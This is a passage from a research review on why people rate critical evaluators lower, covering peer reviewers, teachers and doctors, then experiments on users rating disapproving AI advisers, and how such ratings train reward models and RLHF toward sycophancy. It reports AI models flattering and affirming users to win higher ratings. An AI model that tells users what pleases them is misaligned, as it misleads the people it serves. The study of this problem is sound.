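The reasoning in the essay example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an author is 70% sure that her paper is good and 70% sure that a reviewer is reliable, and that reliable reviewers are right 90% of the time. She should then be about 75% sure that the reviewer is reliable after a favourable review, and 61% sure after an unfavourable one. If she were only 25% sure of her paper at the start, the order would reverse, to 58% after a favourable review and 77% after an unfavourable one. The figures are only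 illustrative, because a prediction about acceptance is not quite a belief about quality, but they suggest that overconfidence alone could make authors prefer the reviewers who accept their papers.

Authors also have some reason to distrust a rejection. Rastogi and colleagues found that authors who ranked their own papers disagreed with the conference's decisions about a third of the time. Co-authors ranking the same papers disagreed with each other about as often.

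### Padded reviews

People with no stake in a paper misjudge reviews too. In a separate randomised experiment, Goldberg and colleagues lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. They then gave 458 researchers who had not reviewed the papers either the original or the padded version of one review.

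The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Raters thought the padded versions were better on every quality they were asked about, especially on covering everything a review should. The gain of 0.56 points is about two-fifths of the drop in the rating authors give a reviewer for recommending rejection.

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the padding must have caused the difference. The result also complicates the comparison with authors, because it means that irrelevant features can influence the disinterested ratings used to match the 418 pairs. The researchers limited this problem by matching the reviews on length.

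### Whether rated reviewers go easy on papers

A reviewer who wanted a high rating from authors would do well to recommend acceptance and write a long review, but nobody has shown that reviewers do this to improve their ratings. The NeurIPS study could not test this because its ratings had no consequences for reviewers. Authors gave hostile reviewers lower ratings even though the lack of consequences meant they had nothing to gain by it.

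Some researchers want conferences to attach consequences to authors' ratings of reviews, so that careful reviewers receive credit. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) warns that reviewers who fairly judge a paper to be weak could then face retaliation. To reduce this risk, *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposes that authors rate a review after reading only the reviewer's summary of the paper and its strengths. The conference would reveal the weaknesses and scores afterwards.

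However, authors would be rating the part of the review they care about least. *Want Better ML Reviews?* points out that the scheme cannot detect poor negative reviews, which are probably what most authors complain about. A reviewer who rejects a paper after misreading its main proof could still get full marks for an accurate summary. The scheme might also reward reviewers for writing generous lists of strengths, which would be another kind of leniency.

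### Authors rating AI-written reviews

Authors have recently begun to rate reviews written by AI. In the largest trial, the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, collected 5,834 survey responses, including 575 from authors about AI reviews and 2,500 from authors about human reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2.

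Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantages in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and thoroughness (0.48). They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to make technical errors of their own. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

One possible reason is that the AI reviews listed a paper's weaknesses but gave no scores or recommendation. If authors mark reviewers down more for verdicts than for criticisms, the human reviewers were at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their comments.

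That cannot be the whole explanation, since committee members had no paper at stake and still leaned towards the AI reviews. Authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones whether their papers were accepted or rejected. Their ratings varied more for human reviews than for AI reviews. Human reviewers may differ more in how careful they are, or authors' ratings may depend on the reviewers' verdicts, and the survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

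The AI reviews also demanded less of authors. In the blog post *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the computational biologist Heng Li points out that AAAI did not require authors to answer them point by point. Li accepts that authors may simply choose the review that asks them to do less, but thinks missing the central scientific issues in a long review is a much worse fault. He also cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

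A smaller study, *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Leblanc and Picek, 2026), surveyed 56 authors at two computer science venues who had received a labelled ChatGPT review as well as human reviews. More than half trusted the AI review less than the human ones, but 82% used at least some of its suggestions in the final version of their papers.

Their distrust had some basis. Two-thirds of the authors reported some inaccuracy, mostly minor. At one venue, where the papers described competition entries, ChatGPT criticised several for lacking things that only an ordinary research article would need. The organisers there had also told the model to act more like "Reviewer 2", academic slang for a hostile reviewer, because its first attempts had been too positive. At the other venue, one author had received two accepts and a weak accept from human reviewers, while ChatGPT's scores averaged a weak reject.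 The author complained that it had "hugely amplified" limitations openly stated in the paper. The author may have been self-protective, or ChatGPT may really have judged the paper by the wrong standard.

When AI reviews include scores, the scores tend to be high. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared reviews written entirely by AI with human reviews of papers of similar quality, and the AI scores were substantially higher at every level of quality. An author who prefers such an AI review may be responding to its high scores.

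Judges other than the papers' authors avoid that problem but have others. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better on every measure they could construct, even when compared with unusually good human reviews. They also describe a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Li objects that the former editors who judged reviews for King and Worthington had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would.

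These studies all compare AI reviewers with human reviewers. To find out whether authors rate an AI reviewer lower because its review is unfavourable, a conference would need to show authors favourable and unfavourable AI reviews of equal quality. None of these studies did this.

### Students rating their teachers

Sinclair and Kunda found that students with worse grades rated their teachers lower, but good teaching could have raised both the grades and the ratings.

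Wellesley College in the United States capped the average grade in most courses at a B+. Departments that had been grading generously, mainly in the humanities and social sciences, had to lower their grades, while economics and the sciences already graded below the cap. In *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014) compared the two groups before and after the change. They found that students' ratings of professors fell in the departments that had to lower grades, relative to the others.

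The professors had not chosen to become stricter, and they are unlikely to have all become worse teachers in the same year, so the result is good evidence that lower grades reduce ratings. The evidence is imperfect because students also moved away from the affected departments, so the students who rated the professors after the change may have differed from those who rated them before.

Testing whether ratings track learning is hard because students usually choose their courses and lecturers usually set their own exams, so a high average mark can mean good teaching, able students or an easy exam. The United States Air Force Academy removes most of these differences by assigning students at random to sections of its compulsory courses, which share a syllabus and an exam. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used this random assignment to measure how much each professor's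 students learned in the professor's own course and the later courses that built on it.

Professors whose students did well in the current course got better ratings, but their students tended to do worse in later courses. The professors who prepared students best for later work got lower ratings. One interpretation is that some professors taught mainly what the exam would cover, which pleased students at the time, while others demanded a deeper understanding that students valued less when they gave their ratings.

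In *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found much the same at Bocconi University in Milan. Students' ratings also varied with the weather, so they partly reflected how pleasant the experience had been.

Older reviews reported that students learn more from highly rated teachers. *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) re-examined studies in which several teachers taught sections of the same course and gave the same exam. The positive results came largely from small studies, and the re-analysis found essentially no relationship between ratings and learning after adjusting for this.

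Together these studies establish that lower grades reduce ratings, and they make it hard to defend the ratings as a measure of how much students learn. They don't show that students who get bad grades rate their teachers unfairly, because a student who worked hard and failed may have a reasonable complaint that exam averages don't reveal.

It is much less certain that teachers respond with easier grading. They have a motive where ratings count towards promotion, and Stroebe (2020) argues in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation* that they act on it. Grades at American universities have risen sharply since the 1960s, and the use of student ratings spread over much of the same period. But universities also began competing harder for students then, and individual lecturers may have raised grades because their colleagues did. A university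 could test the claim by letting ratings count towards promotion in randomly chosen departments and comparing the grades lecturers give with their students' results on exams that someone else marks.

### Patients rating their doctors

A doctor who refuses a patient's request can imply, without exactly criticising the patient, that the patient has misjudged the illness or, if the request is for strong painkillers, that the doctor suspects the patient's motives.

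Jerant, Fenton and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction*, studied 1,319 visits to 56 family doctors at a Californian medical centre. Patients reported what they had asked for and whether they had got it, and rated the doctor. The doctors fulfilled about 85% of requests. The table shows how much lower satisfaction was after a refusal than after a fulfilled request of the same type. A drop of 20 percentile points would move a patient from the middle of the satisfaction ranking to below 70% of the others.

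| Request the doctor refused | Drop in satisfaction (percentile points) |
|---|---|
| A new medicine other than a painkiller or antibiotic | 20 |
| Referral to a specialist | 20 |
| Pain medication | 11 |
| Laboratory test | 9 |

The researchers adjusted for patients' health, personality and worry about their health, among other things, which makes it less likely that the refused patients were just harder to please. They did not measure whether each request was medically sensible, so some of the refused patients may have needed the referral and been right to rate the doctor lower.

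Refusing antibiotics made no detectable difference in that study, but only 107 visits included a request for them. A much larger study did find a difference. *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction in Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) analysed 8,437 online consultations for coughs, sore throats and similar complaints. Of the patients who received an antibiotic, 91% gave the doctor five stars, compared with 86% of those who received some other medicine and 72.5% of those who received no prescription.

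Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause most of these infections, so many of the most satisfied patients had probably received a drug that could not help them. This is evidence against better care as the explanation for their satisfaction, though it isn't decisive, because the researchers could not check each diagnosis. Satisfaction also seems to have depended more on receiving some treatment than on receiving an antibiotic, perhaps because a patient given even a nasal spray has had the complaint taken seriously.

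Patients' ratings contain some information about the quality of care. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013), in *A Systematic Review of Evidence on the Links Between Patient Experience and Clinical Safety and Effectiveness*, found that patients' reports of good experiences generally went along with safer and more effective treatment. Patients rate doctors lower after some refusals, and medical quality probably does not account for all of the drop, but nobody has established how much of it is unreasonable.

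Doctors seem to give patients what they think the patients want. Mangione-Smith, McGlynn and colleagues (1999), in *The Relationship Between Perceived Parental Expectations and Pediatrician Antimicrobial Prescribing Behavior*, studied doctors treating children whose infections the doctors believed were viral. The doctors prescribed an antibiotic 62% of the time if they thought the parent wanted one, and 7% of the time if they did not. Parents who had hoped for antibiotics and did not get them were no less satisfied than the rest, but parents were less satisfied if the doctor had not communicated with them as they had expected.

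These doctors may have been trying to please the parent in front of them, without thinking about ratings. The evidence on ratings themselves comes mostly from doctors' own reports. *Impact of Patient Satisfaction Ratings on Physicians and Clinical Care* (Zgierska, Rabago and Miller, 2014) reports a survey of 155 doctors, almost half of whom believed that pressure for better scores led to inappropriate care, including unnecessary antibiotics and opioids. Doctors who resent being rated may have been more likely to respond, and the survey recorded opinions about the effect of ratings without measuring the effect itself.

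Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, used to adjust its payments to hospitals partly according to patients' answers to questions about how their pain was managed. Doctors complained that this pushed them to prescribe opioids. Medicare removed the questions from its payment formula starting in 2018, though it said it knew of no scientific study linking the scores to opioid prescribing.

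## How people rate AI systems that criticise or disagree with them

Suppose the writer pastes her essay into a chatbot, and it makes the same complaints as Daniel. She might dismiss them because they come from a machine, which would give her an extra reason to think badly of the critic. Or they might hurt less because the chatbot will not repeat its opinion to her friends, and she would then have less need to think badly of it.

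These expectations are about different things. Distrust of machines should lower the chatbot's rating whatever its verdict. Suppose the writer is again 80% sure of her essay but gives the chatbot only a 50% chance of being a reliable reader, compared with 70% for Daniel. The same calculation as before puts the chatbot's reliability at 60% after praise and 34% after criticism, a gap of about 25 percentage points, compared with 23 for Daniel. She trusts the chatbot less than she trusts Daniel after either verdict, but criticism lowers her trust in each by about the same amount relative to praise. The chatbot's criticism also leaves her more confident in the essay than Daniel's did (63% rather than 53%).

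If criticism from a machine threatens people less than criticism from a person, the gap between people's ratings of favourable and unfavourable evaluators should be smaller for machines, because self-protection would add less to it. To test this, researchers have to give people favourable and unfavourable evaluations from both machines and humans.

### Robots, algorithms and labels

Long before chatbots became common, researchers asked people to rate machines that judged them. In 2011, You and colleagues had a robot evaluate 63 people, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Later researchers studied software that makes decisions. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wang, Harper and Zhu as evidence that people think algorithms are fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favours them. Similarly, the Belgian students rated Professor Demuynck's grading system lower after imagining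 that they had failed. But when an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, a low rating may be a complaint about the loss and have little to do with wounded pride.

In recent experiments, researchers have labelled messages as coming from an AI or a person, regardless of who wrote them. According to Cheng and colleagues, the AI label does not make messages less persuasive, although people prefer human company when they want emotional engagement. That work concerns persuasion and empathy, and a persuasive message need not contain a judgment of the person reading it.

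### Disapproval from an AI adviser

Cheng and colleagues tested disapproval directly in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict with someone in their lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. For some participants, the model endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, while for others it disapproved.

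The participants then rated the quality of the model's responses and how much they trusted the model. The trust questions separate some of the judgments that other studies combine. *Performance trust* averages four ratings, including how capable and dependable the model seemed. *Moral trust* averages six, including how truthful, genuine and considerate it seemed, so it mixes sincerity with warmth.

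People who met with disapproval gave lower ratings for quality (by 0.46 points), performance trust (0.43) and moral trust (0.45), on scales that run up to 7. They were also less inclined to use the model again. So they judged the model's ability less favourably, as well as feeling worse about it.

The drop in rated quality was modest, about a third of a standard deviation judging by the published margins of error. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the affirmed group would rate the responses higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time. The disapproving model still scored around 5 out of 7. Performance trust in it was also lower by about a third of a standard deviation, less than half the drop that Gnepp and colleagues found when managers rated the qualifications of people who had criticised them. But those managers chose which critics to remember, so we can't safely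 conclude that people are more forgiving of machines.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. The researchers used GPT-4o's reply as the affirming version, then had GPT-4o rewrite it to reach the opposite verdict, using the Reddit users' arguments but keeping its own style. Across all three experiments, people rated the affirming responses 9 to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones.

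In the imagined disputes, the critical reply agreed with the crowd, so if the crowd was roughly right, people gave higher ratings to worse advice. They may not have done this to protect their pride, however, because the affirming replies also convinced them. In the first of these experiments, people who read an affirming reply rated themselves about two points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who read a critical one. Someone who believes they did nothing wrong will naturally think that a reply agreeing with them is accurate. The experiments had no observers who read the same disputes without imagining themselves in them. Such a group might have shown whether being the target mattered.

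The critical replies also influenced people who rated them lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. A low rating for a critical reply is therefore poor evidence that the user ignored it.

### The same advice from a human

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from another person and the rest that it came from an AI. GPT-4o had written all the replies, which were the same for both groups. The table shows how many points affirmation and the human label each added.

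| What people rated | Added by affirming the person | Added by the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Performance trust | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Moral trust | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| Willingness to ask again | 0.96 | 0.67 |

People rated advice lower for coming from a machine, especially on honesty and goodwill, perhaps because they doubt that a machine can be sincere at all. Whether the advice sided with the user seems to have affected quality ratings somewhat more than whether it was labelled as coming from a machine or a human. On these figures, a chatbot that takes the user's side would be rated slightly higher for quality than a human who does not, but lower for integrity.

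This fits the expectation that people trust machines less whatever they say, but it does not settle whether criticism from a machine threatens people less. Testing that requires comparing the effect of disapproval from the "AI" with the effect of disapproval from the "human". Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these effects on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. For ratings of quality and trust, their article reports the effects of the verdict and the label separately.

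Even a direct test might have missed a real difference between how much people penalise an AI and how much they penalise a person. With about 200 people in each of the four groups, chance alone could easily shift the comparison by half a point, more than half the effect of affirmation on quality. The experiment is good evidence that people rate an AI lower for disapproving of them, but weak evidence that they penalise a person equally.

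### Whether a friendly tone helps

People may rate a critical reply lower because it sounds cold. In the remaining experiment, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues therefore varied the style as well as the verdict. Each reply came in an impersonal version and a warm, casual version that sounded like a close friend. The researchers later maintained in a letter to *Science* that this difference in style "does not account for the observed effects" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

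Warmth did not detectably change the advantage of affirming replies in ratings of response quality. Moral trust was an exception. In the impersonal style, the affirming adviser scored 0.61 points higher on moral trust than the critical one. Cheng and colleagues' estimates in an earlier version of the paper imply that this gap disappeared in the warm style, as warmth raised the critical adviser's score by about 0.4 points and lowered the affirming adviser's by about 0.2.

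These estimates are imprecise, and the interaction only just reached statistical significance in the published article. But they suggest that a chatbot can tell people they are wrong without seeming less honest or well-meaning if it does so in a friendly way, and that people may become slightly suspicious of an adviser that is both warm and entirely on their side.

### Political disagreement and bias

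People tend to think a chatbot is biased when it argues against their political views. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people talked briefly with chatbots. In *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, Hedrih (2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to validate some participants' views on gun control and to question those of others. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o when it had no special instructions, and a fourth talked to it about cats and dogs.

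The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third tested several companies' models. People viewed the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the agreeable ones as unbiased.

People had some reason to call the chatbot that challenged their beliefs biased, because a chatbot instructed to do that will probably give a one-sided account. But they did not call the chatbot that validated their beliefs biased, even though it had the opposite instructions and was just as likely to be one-sided.

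Self-protection is only one way to explain the difference. A woman who is nearly certain that gun control saves lives will expect an impartial source to agree with her, so when the chatbot disagrees, she can infer that it is biased without feeling insulted. Hovland and Weiss's students judged authors in a similar way. But Rathje and colleagues decided which participants the chatbot would disagree with, so differences between people who agree with chatbots and people who do not cannot explain their results.

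As with the personal disputes, chatbots that participants thought biased could still have some influence on them. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the disagreeable chatbot in the first experiment made people's attitudes 2.28 percentage points less extreme compared with the group that discussed pets, while the agreeable one made them 2.68 points more extreme. Both changes were small.

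The third experiment separated the facts a chatbot offered from its approval or disapproval. Attitudes became more extreme mainly because of one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment of the conversation depended on validation. A user's enjoyment may therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive the content was.

Cheng and colleagues found no comparable difference in perceived bias. In their own descriptions of the AI, participants called it "objective" or "fair" about equally often whether or not it had affirmed them. People may suspect bias more readily in political arguments than in advice about a family quarrel. The difference in methods may also matter, because people who wouldn't call an AI "biased" unprompted may still rate it as biased on a questionnaire.

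### An assistant that stands its ground

Users have also rated an assistant that disagrees only when it has a reason to. Naveed and Fain used instructions to create several versions of a small OpenAI model. They told the *objective* version to put accuracy first, point out flaws in the user's reasoning, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They told two sycophantic versions to support the user, one mildly and one strongly, and gave the default version no such instructions.

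Each of 200 people talked with one version of the assistant about three proposals: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the assistant on five-point scales. The table shows how much lower the objective version's ratings were than those of each other version, after statistical adjustment.

| Compared with | Respect | Satisfaction |
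|---|---|---|
| The default assistant | 0.78 lower | 0.64 lower |
| The mildly sycophantic assistant | 0.71 lower | 0.47 lower |
| The strongly sycophantic assistant | 0.81 lower | 0.52 lower |

People also trusted the objective assistant less than the default one, by 0.52 points. Respect dropped the most, but it concerns how the assistant treated people and is close to what earlier experiments called warmth. The drop in trust is better evidence of source derogation, although a single question about trust can't show whether people doubted the assistant's knowledge or its fairness.

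Naveed and Fain call the result an "accuracy-approval gap". On a separate test in which someone repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. The participants never saw the objective version hold to a correct answer, because they were discussing policies on which reasonable people differ. The study therefore cannot show whether they would have rated it higher if they had known it was more accurate.

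Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed the tone of the conversation as well as the amount of agreement. An assistant that never changes its position may seem stubborn, and people can dislike stubbornness even in someone who shares their opinion.

The disagreement lowered some people's confidence in their own view, which fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default. They changed their opinions about equally often with both versions. Becoming less sure of a badly supported view is a benefit, but people may not feel grateful for it.

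### Penalising critics or rewarding flatterers

As with Ruth and Daniel, a gap between the ratings of an affirming AI and a critical one may arise because people reward praise, penalise criticism, or both. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group to separate these effects. When they tried neutral responses, people often took them as implicit approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. To make the neutral AI, they generated ordinary responses and had a model remove any language that validated the user. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two AIs. The sycophantic AI scored higher for making people feel valued (by 0.73 standard deviations) and for emotional support (0.54), but there was no detectable difference for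 information and practical advice (0.07).

Nobody criticised the people in this experiment, so the higher scores were a response to affirmation. People gave the affirming AI higher scores for making them feel supported, but not for the practical value of its advice. Some of the difference may also reflect a dislike of the neutral AI, since a reply with every kind word removed can sound curt.

In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled systems: one that affirmed them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. All three systems had the same instructions on tone. When asked which system they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the affirming one, compared with about a third expected by chance.

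The affirming system therefore got 273 votes. The test statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues report is consistent with only one split of the other 227 votes between the neutral system and the one that challenged people, with 125 for one and 102 for the other. It doesn't show which of the two got more, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. People strongly favoured the affirming system and showed no clear preference between the other two.

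People who chose the affirming system were more likely than the others to say that their system had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people did not choose the affirming system for the quality of its advice, which slightly overstates the finding. If people in all three groups cited useful advice about equally often, most of those who cited it had chosen the affirming system, because that group was the largest. Usefulness does not explain why more people chose the affirming system, but many of them may still have thought its advice was the best.

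People who chose the challenging system were more likely than those who chose the affirming one to call its advice the most objective. So some users, unlike most people in the political experiments, take disagreement as a sign of impartiality. However, these users had chosen the challenging system themselves, and people who found it biased had presumably chosen another.

Short conversations might favour a flattering system, since the benefits of good advice can take weeks to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some talked to one of the three systems every other day, and others talked to none. The researchers chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. People still found the affirming system more helpful than the neutral or the challenging one, and its advantage in making them feel understood grew over time.

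### More flattery than people want

People do not keep raising their ratings as an AI becomes more agreeable. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, neither sycophantic version scored detectably higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. The default was already agreeable, giving the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 55% for the objective version.

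Extra flattery lowered ratings in a larger experiment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of thirty, including how to invest money and how much to give to someone else. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a standard AI model, and others talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The standard model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. The difference was 59 points for the sycophantic version.

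People found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again for a later decision, though this result was weaker (p < .10). Unlike most ratings, their answers about using it again had consequences, because the researchers sometimes acted on them.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like. Their experiment did not include a critical or neutral model, so it does not rule out that people rate models lower for criticising them. Their participants also made decisions that good information could improve, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked people about their private lives, where they may have wanted sympathy more than information.

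Together, these experiments suggest that ratings rise as an AI goes from challenging or neutral to about as agreeable as today's models, then level off or fall as it becomes more agreeable still. A developer who compares a current model only with a more flattering one could therefore find that users dislike flattery and wrongly conclude that they would welcome more criticism.

People may also trust an AI less when they suspect that it is trying to please them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang had people discuss self-driving cars with an AI. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, agreement without flattery increased trust. But when the AI was already friendly, agreeing with the user reduced trust. This discounting is sensible, since a friendly AI may agree only to please the user. Bosses treated subordinates' praise similarly in Kunstman and colleagues' experiments.

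This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding on moral trust, where a warm manner removed the affirming adviser's advantage. It is harder to reconcile with the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which participants kept returning to a supportive AI for three weeks and felt increasingly understood. The findings could both hold, though, because people can feel understood by someone whose judgment they do not quite trust.

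In 2024 Carro also found that people trusted a sycophantic model less than a standard one. Participants could check its answers, and it is easier to notice a model agreeing with a user's mistakes when the question has a correct answer. The Social Sycophancy Scale studies by Rehani and colleagues found that raters disliked obsequiousness. But a chatbot can take the user's side in a quarrel without fawning, and people who dislike fawning may still give higher ratings to a chatbot that calmly tells them they were right.

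### Criticism of people's work

Most of these experiments concern people's conduct or opinions, but the writer asked the chatbot to criticise something she made. People mark critics down less when they expect criticism, as Kim and Goodman found with reviews of public parking. In their letter to *Science*, Cheng and colleagues point out that users may treat one AI system as an adviser, a source of neutral opinions, an editor and an assistant. Users may be more likely to expect criticism when they want an editor than when they want comfort after a quarrel.

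Naveed and Fain came closest to testing this. In a second study, 198 people drafted two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got feedback on each draft at least twice from one of the four versions of the assistant, then revised it. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default, but an AI grader found no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. The main results include ratings of the assistant only for the policy discussions, so they do not show whether people thought less of it for criticising their writing.

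The AAAI-26 authors did rate AI criticism of their own work, but without favourable AI reviews for comparison.

Criticism may also have benefits that a single rating does not show. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one. People liked the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed answers. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the affirming one. People who feel they have learned something from a source have not dismissed it as incompetent, so these users may have liked the challenging chatbot less without respecting it less, as Amabile's readers did with harsh book reviewers.

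The questions developers ask raters could therefore affect the ratings. In the experiments, people who had just received disapproval gave the response a lower rating for overall quality, a judgement close to the feedback users give in everyday use. The effect might be smaller if developers asked only how much the user had learned, or if the raters were professionals with no stake in the conversation, but these experiments asked only the people whose conduct or views were under discussion.

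## From lower ratings to flattering models

How much a model changes in response to lower ratings for criticism depends on how developers turn ratings into rewards and how strongly they train the model to earn those rewards.

To turn comparisons into rewards, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

*chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))*

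Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is one unit higher than the other's has a 73% chance. Developers start with the choices raters made and use the formula to find the rewards that best fit them.

Suppose the writer's essay has a real fault, and a chatbot can either point it out or praise the essay. The criticism is the better answer by 0.5 units, so raters who judge only its quality prefer it 62% of the time. Raters whose own essays are criticised apply a rating penalty of 0.8 units, so they rate the criticism 0.3 units below the praise and prefer it only 43% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices will score the praise 0.3 units higher, just as it would if praise were the better answer.

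### How training enlarges a small preference

Developers cannot safely train a model to maximise reward without limit, because a reward model's scores become unreliable for answers unlike those it was trained on. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of training its chat characters, gives an example. On conversations from users, the reward model rated the twelfth version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. But when Meta tested the twelfth version on real users, use per active user fell by 2.9%.

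Developers therefore usually look for the model that maximises

*average reward − closeness weight × distance from the original model*

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers depart from the original's. The best model by this standard follows a second formula, which Shapira and colleagues use in their analysis:

*new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward ÷ closeness weight)*

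The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to scale the probabilities until they add up to 1.

Suppose the original model criticises the essay half the time and praises it half the time, and the closeness weight is 0.1. Dividing the criticism's deficit of 0.3 by 0.1 gives 3, and e^−3 is about 0.05, so the trained model will criticise the essay about 5% of the time. Without the penalty, the criticism would lead by 0.5 units and the trained model would criticise the essay 99% of the time.

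The trained model avoids criticism much more consistently than the raters, who were nearly evenly split. Much of this difference comes from the low closeness weight. With a weight of 1, the model would criticise 43% of the time, as often as the raters preferred criticism. A penalty can also do harm without reversing the raters' preference. If the raters took off only 0.4 units, the criticism would still lead by 0.1, but the trained model would give it 73% of the time instead of 99%.

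The effect of training also depends on how often the original model criticised the essay. If it had done so 99% of the time, training with the full penalty would lower that only to 83%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training can change a model's behaviour only slightly on questions where it nearly always gives the same kind of answer.

The 0.5 and 0.8 are invented, but earlier results give some idea of realistic sizes. The NeurIPS authors rated accepting reviews above similar rejecting ones 82% of the time, as if acceptance were worth about 1.5 units. The advantage of affirming advice in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations corresponds to about 0.4. Neither study held quality perfectly equal. The formulas are also idealised, because real reward models learn from limited data and real training only approximates the best model.

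### Which raters are targets

Observers have no reason to apply the penalty. The table shows the example's results when some comparisons come from targets and the rest from observers.

| Comparisons from targets | Raters prefer the criticism | Trained model gives the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 99% |
| 25% | 57% | 95% |
| 50% | 52% | 72% |
| 75% | 47% | 27% |
| 100% | 43% | 5% |

The raters' overall preference reverses once targets supply about 62% of the comparisons, so the penalty's effect on a real model depends on where its ratings come from.

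Hired annotators are usually observers and users are often targets, but many contributors to the best-known public datasets fall between the two.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) describes how three of these datasets were made. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. A crowdworker in this role has less to lose from criticism than a real user. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment, designed to study differences in values, records which of four responses annotators in five countries chose.

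Even Arena's visitors are not typical users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) notes that they come to evaluate models, and that their conversations contain more odd and poorly defined tasks than WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models. A visitor who submits a poem to compare two models' comments may not care what either says about it.

Users also give feedback in the messages they write after a model's answer. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, *WildReward* (2026) found that about 82% of users' next messages expressed no view of the answer and 17% expressed a negative one. The feedback developers get from these messages is therefore mostly complaints. Some are unjustified, such as those from users whose requests the model had rightly refused.

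Developers like user ratings because they are free to collect and reflect what customers want. In 2025 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirmed that the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. Meta has become more cautious. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, its reward models for predicting thumbs-up had picked up biases, including one towards flattery at the end of a chat. This made them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, so Meta used them only for ranking.

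### What raters have rewarded

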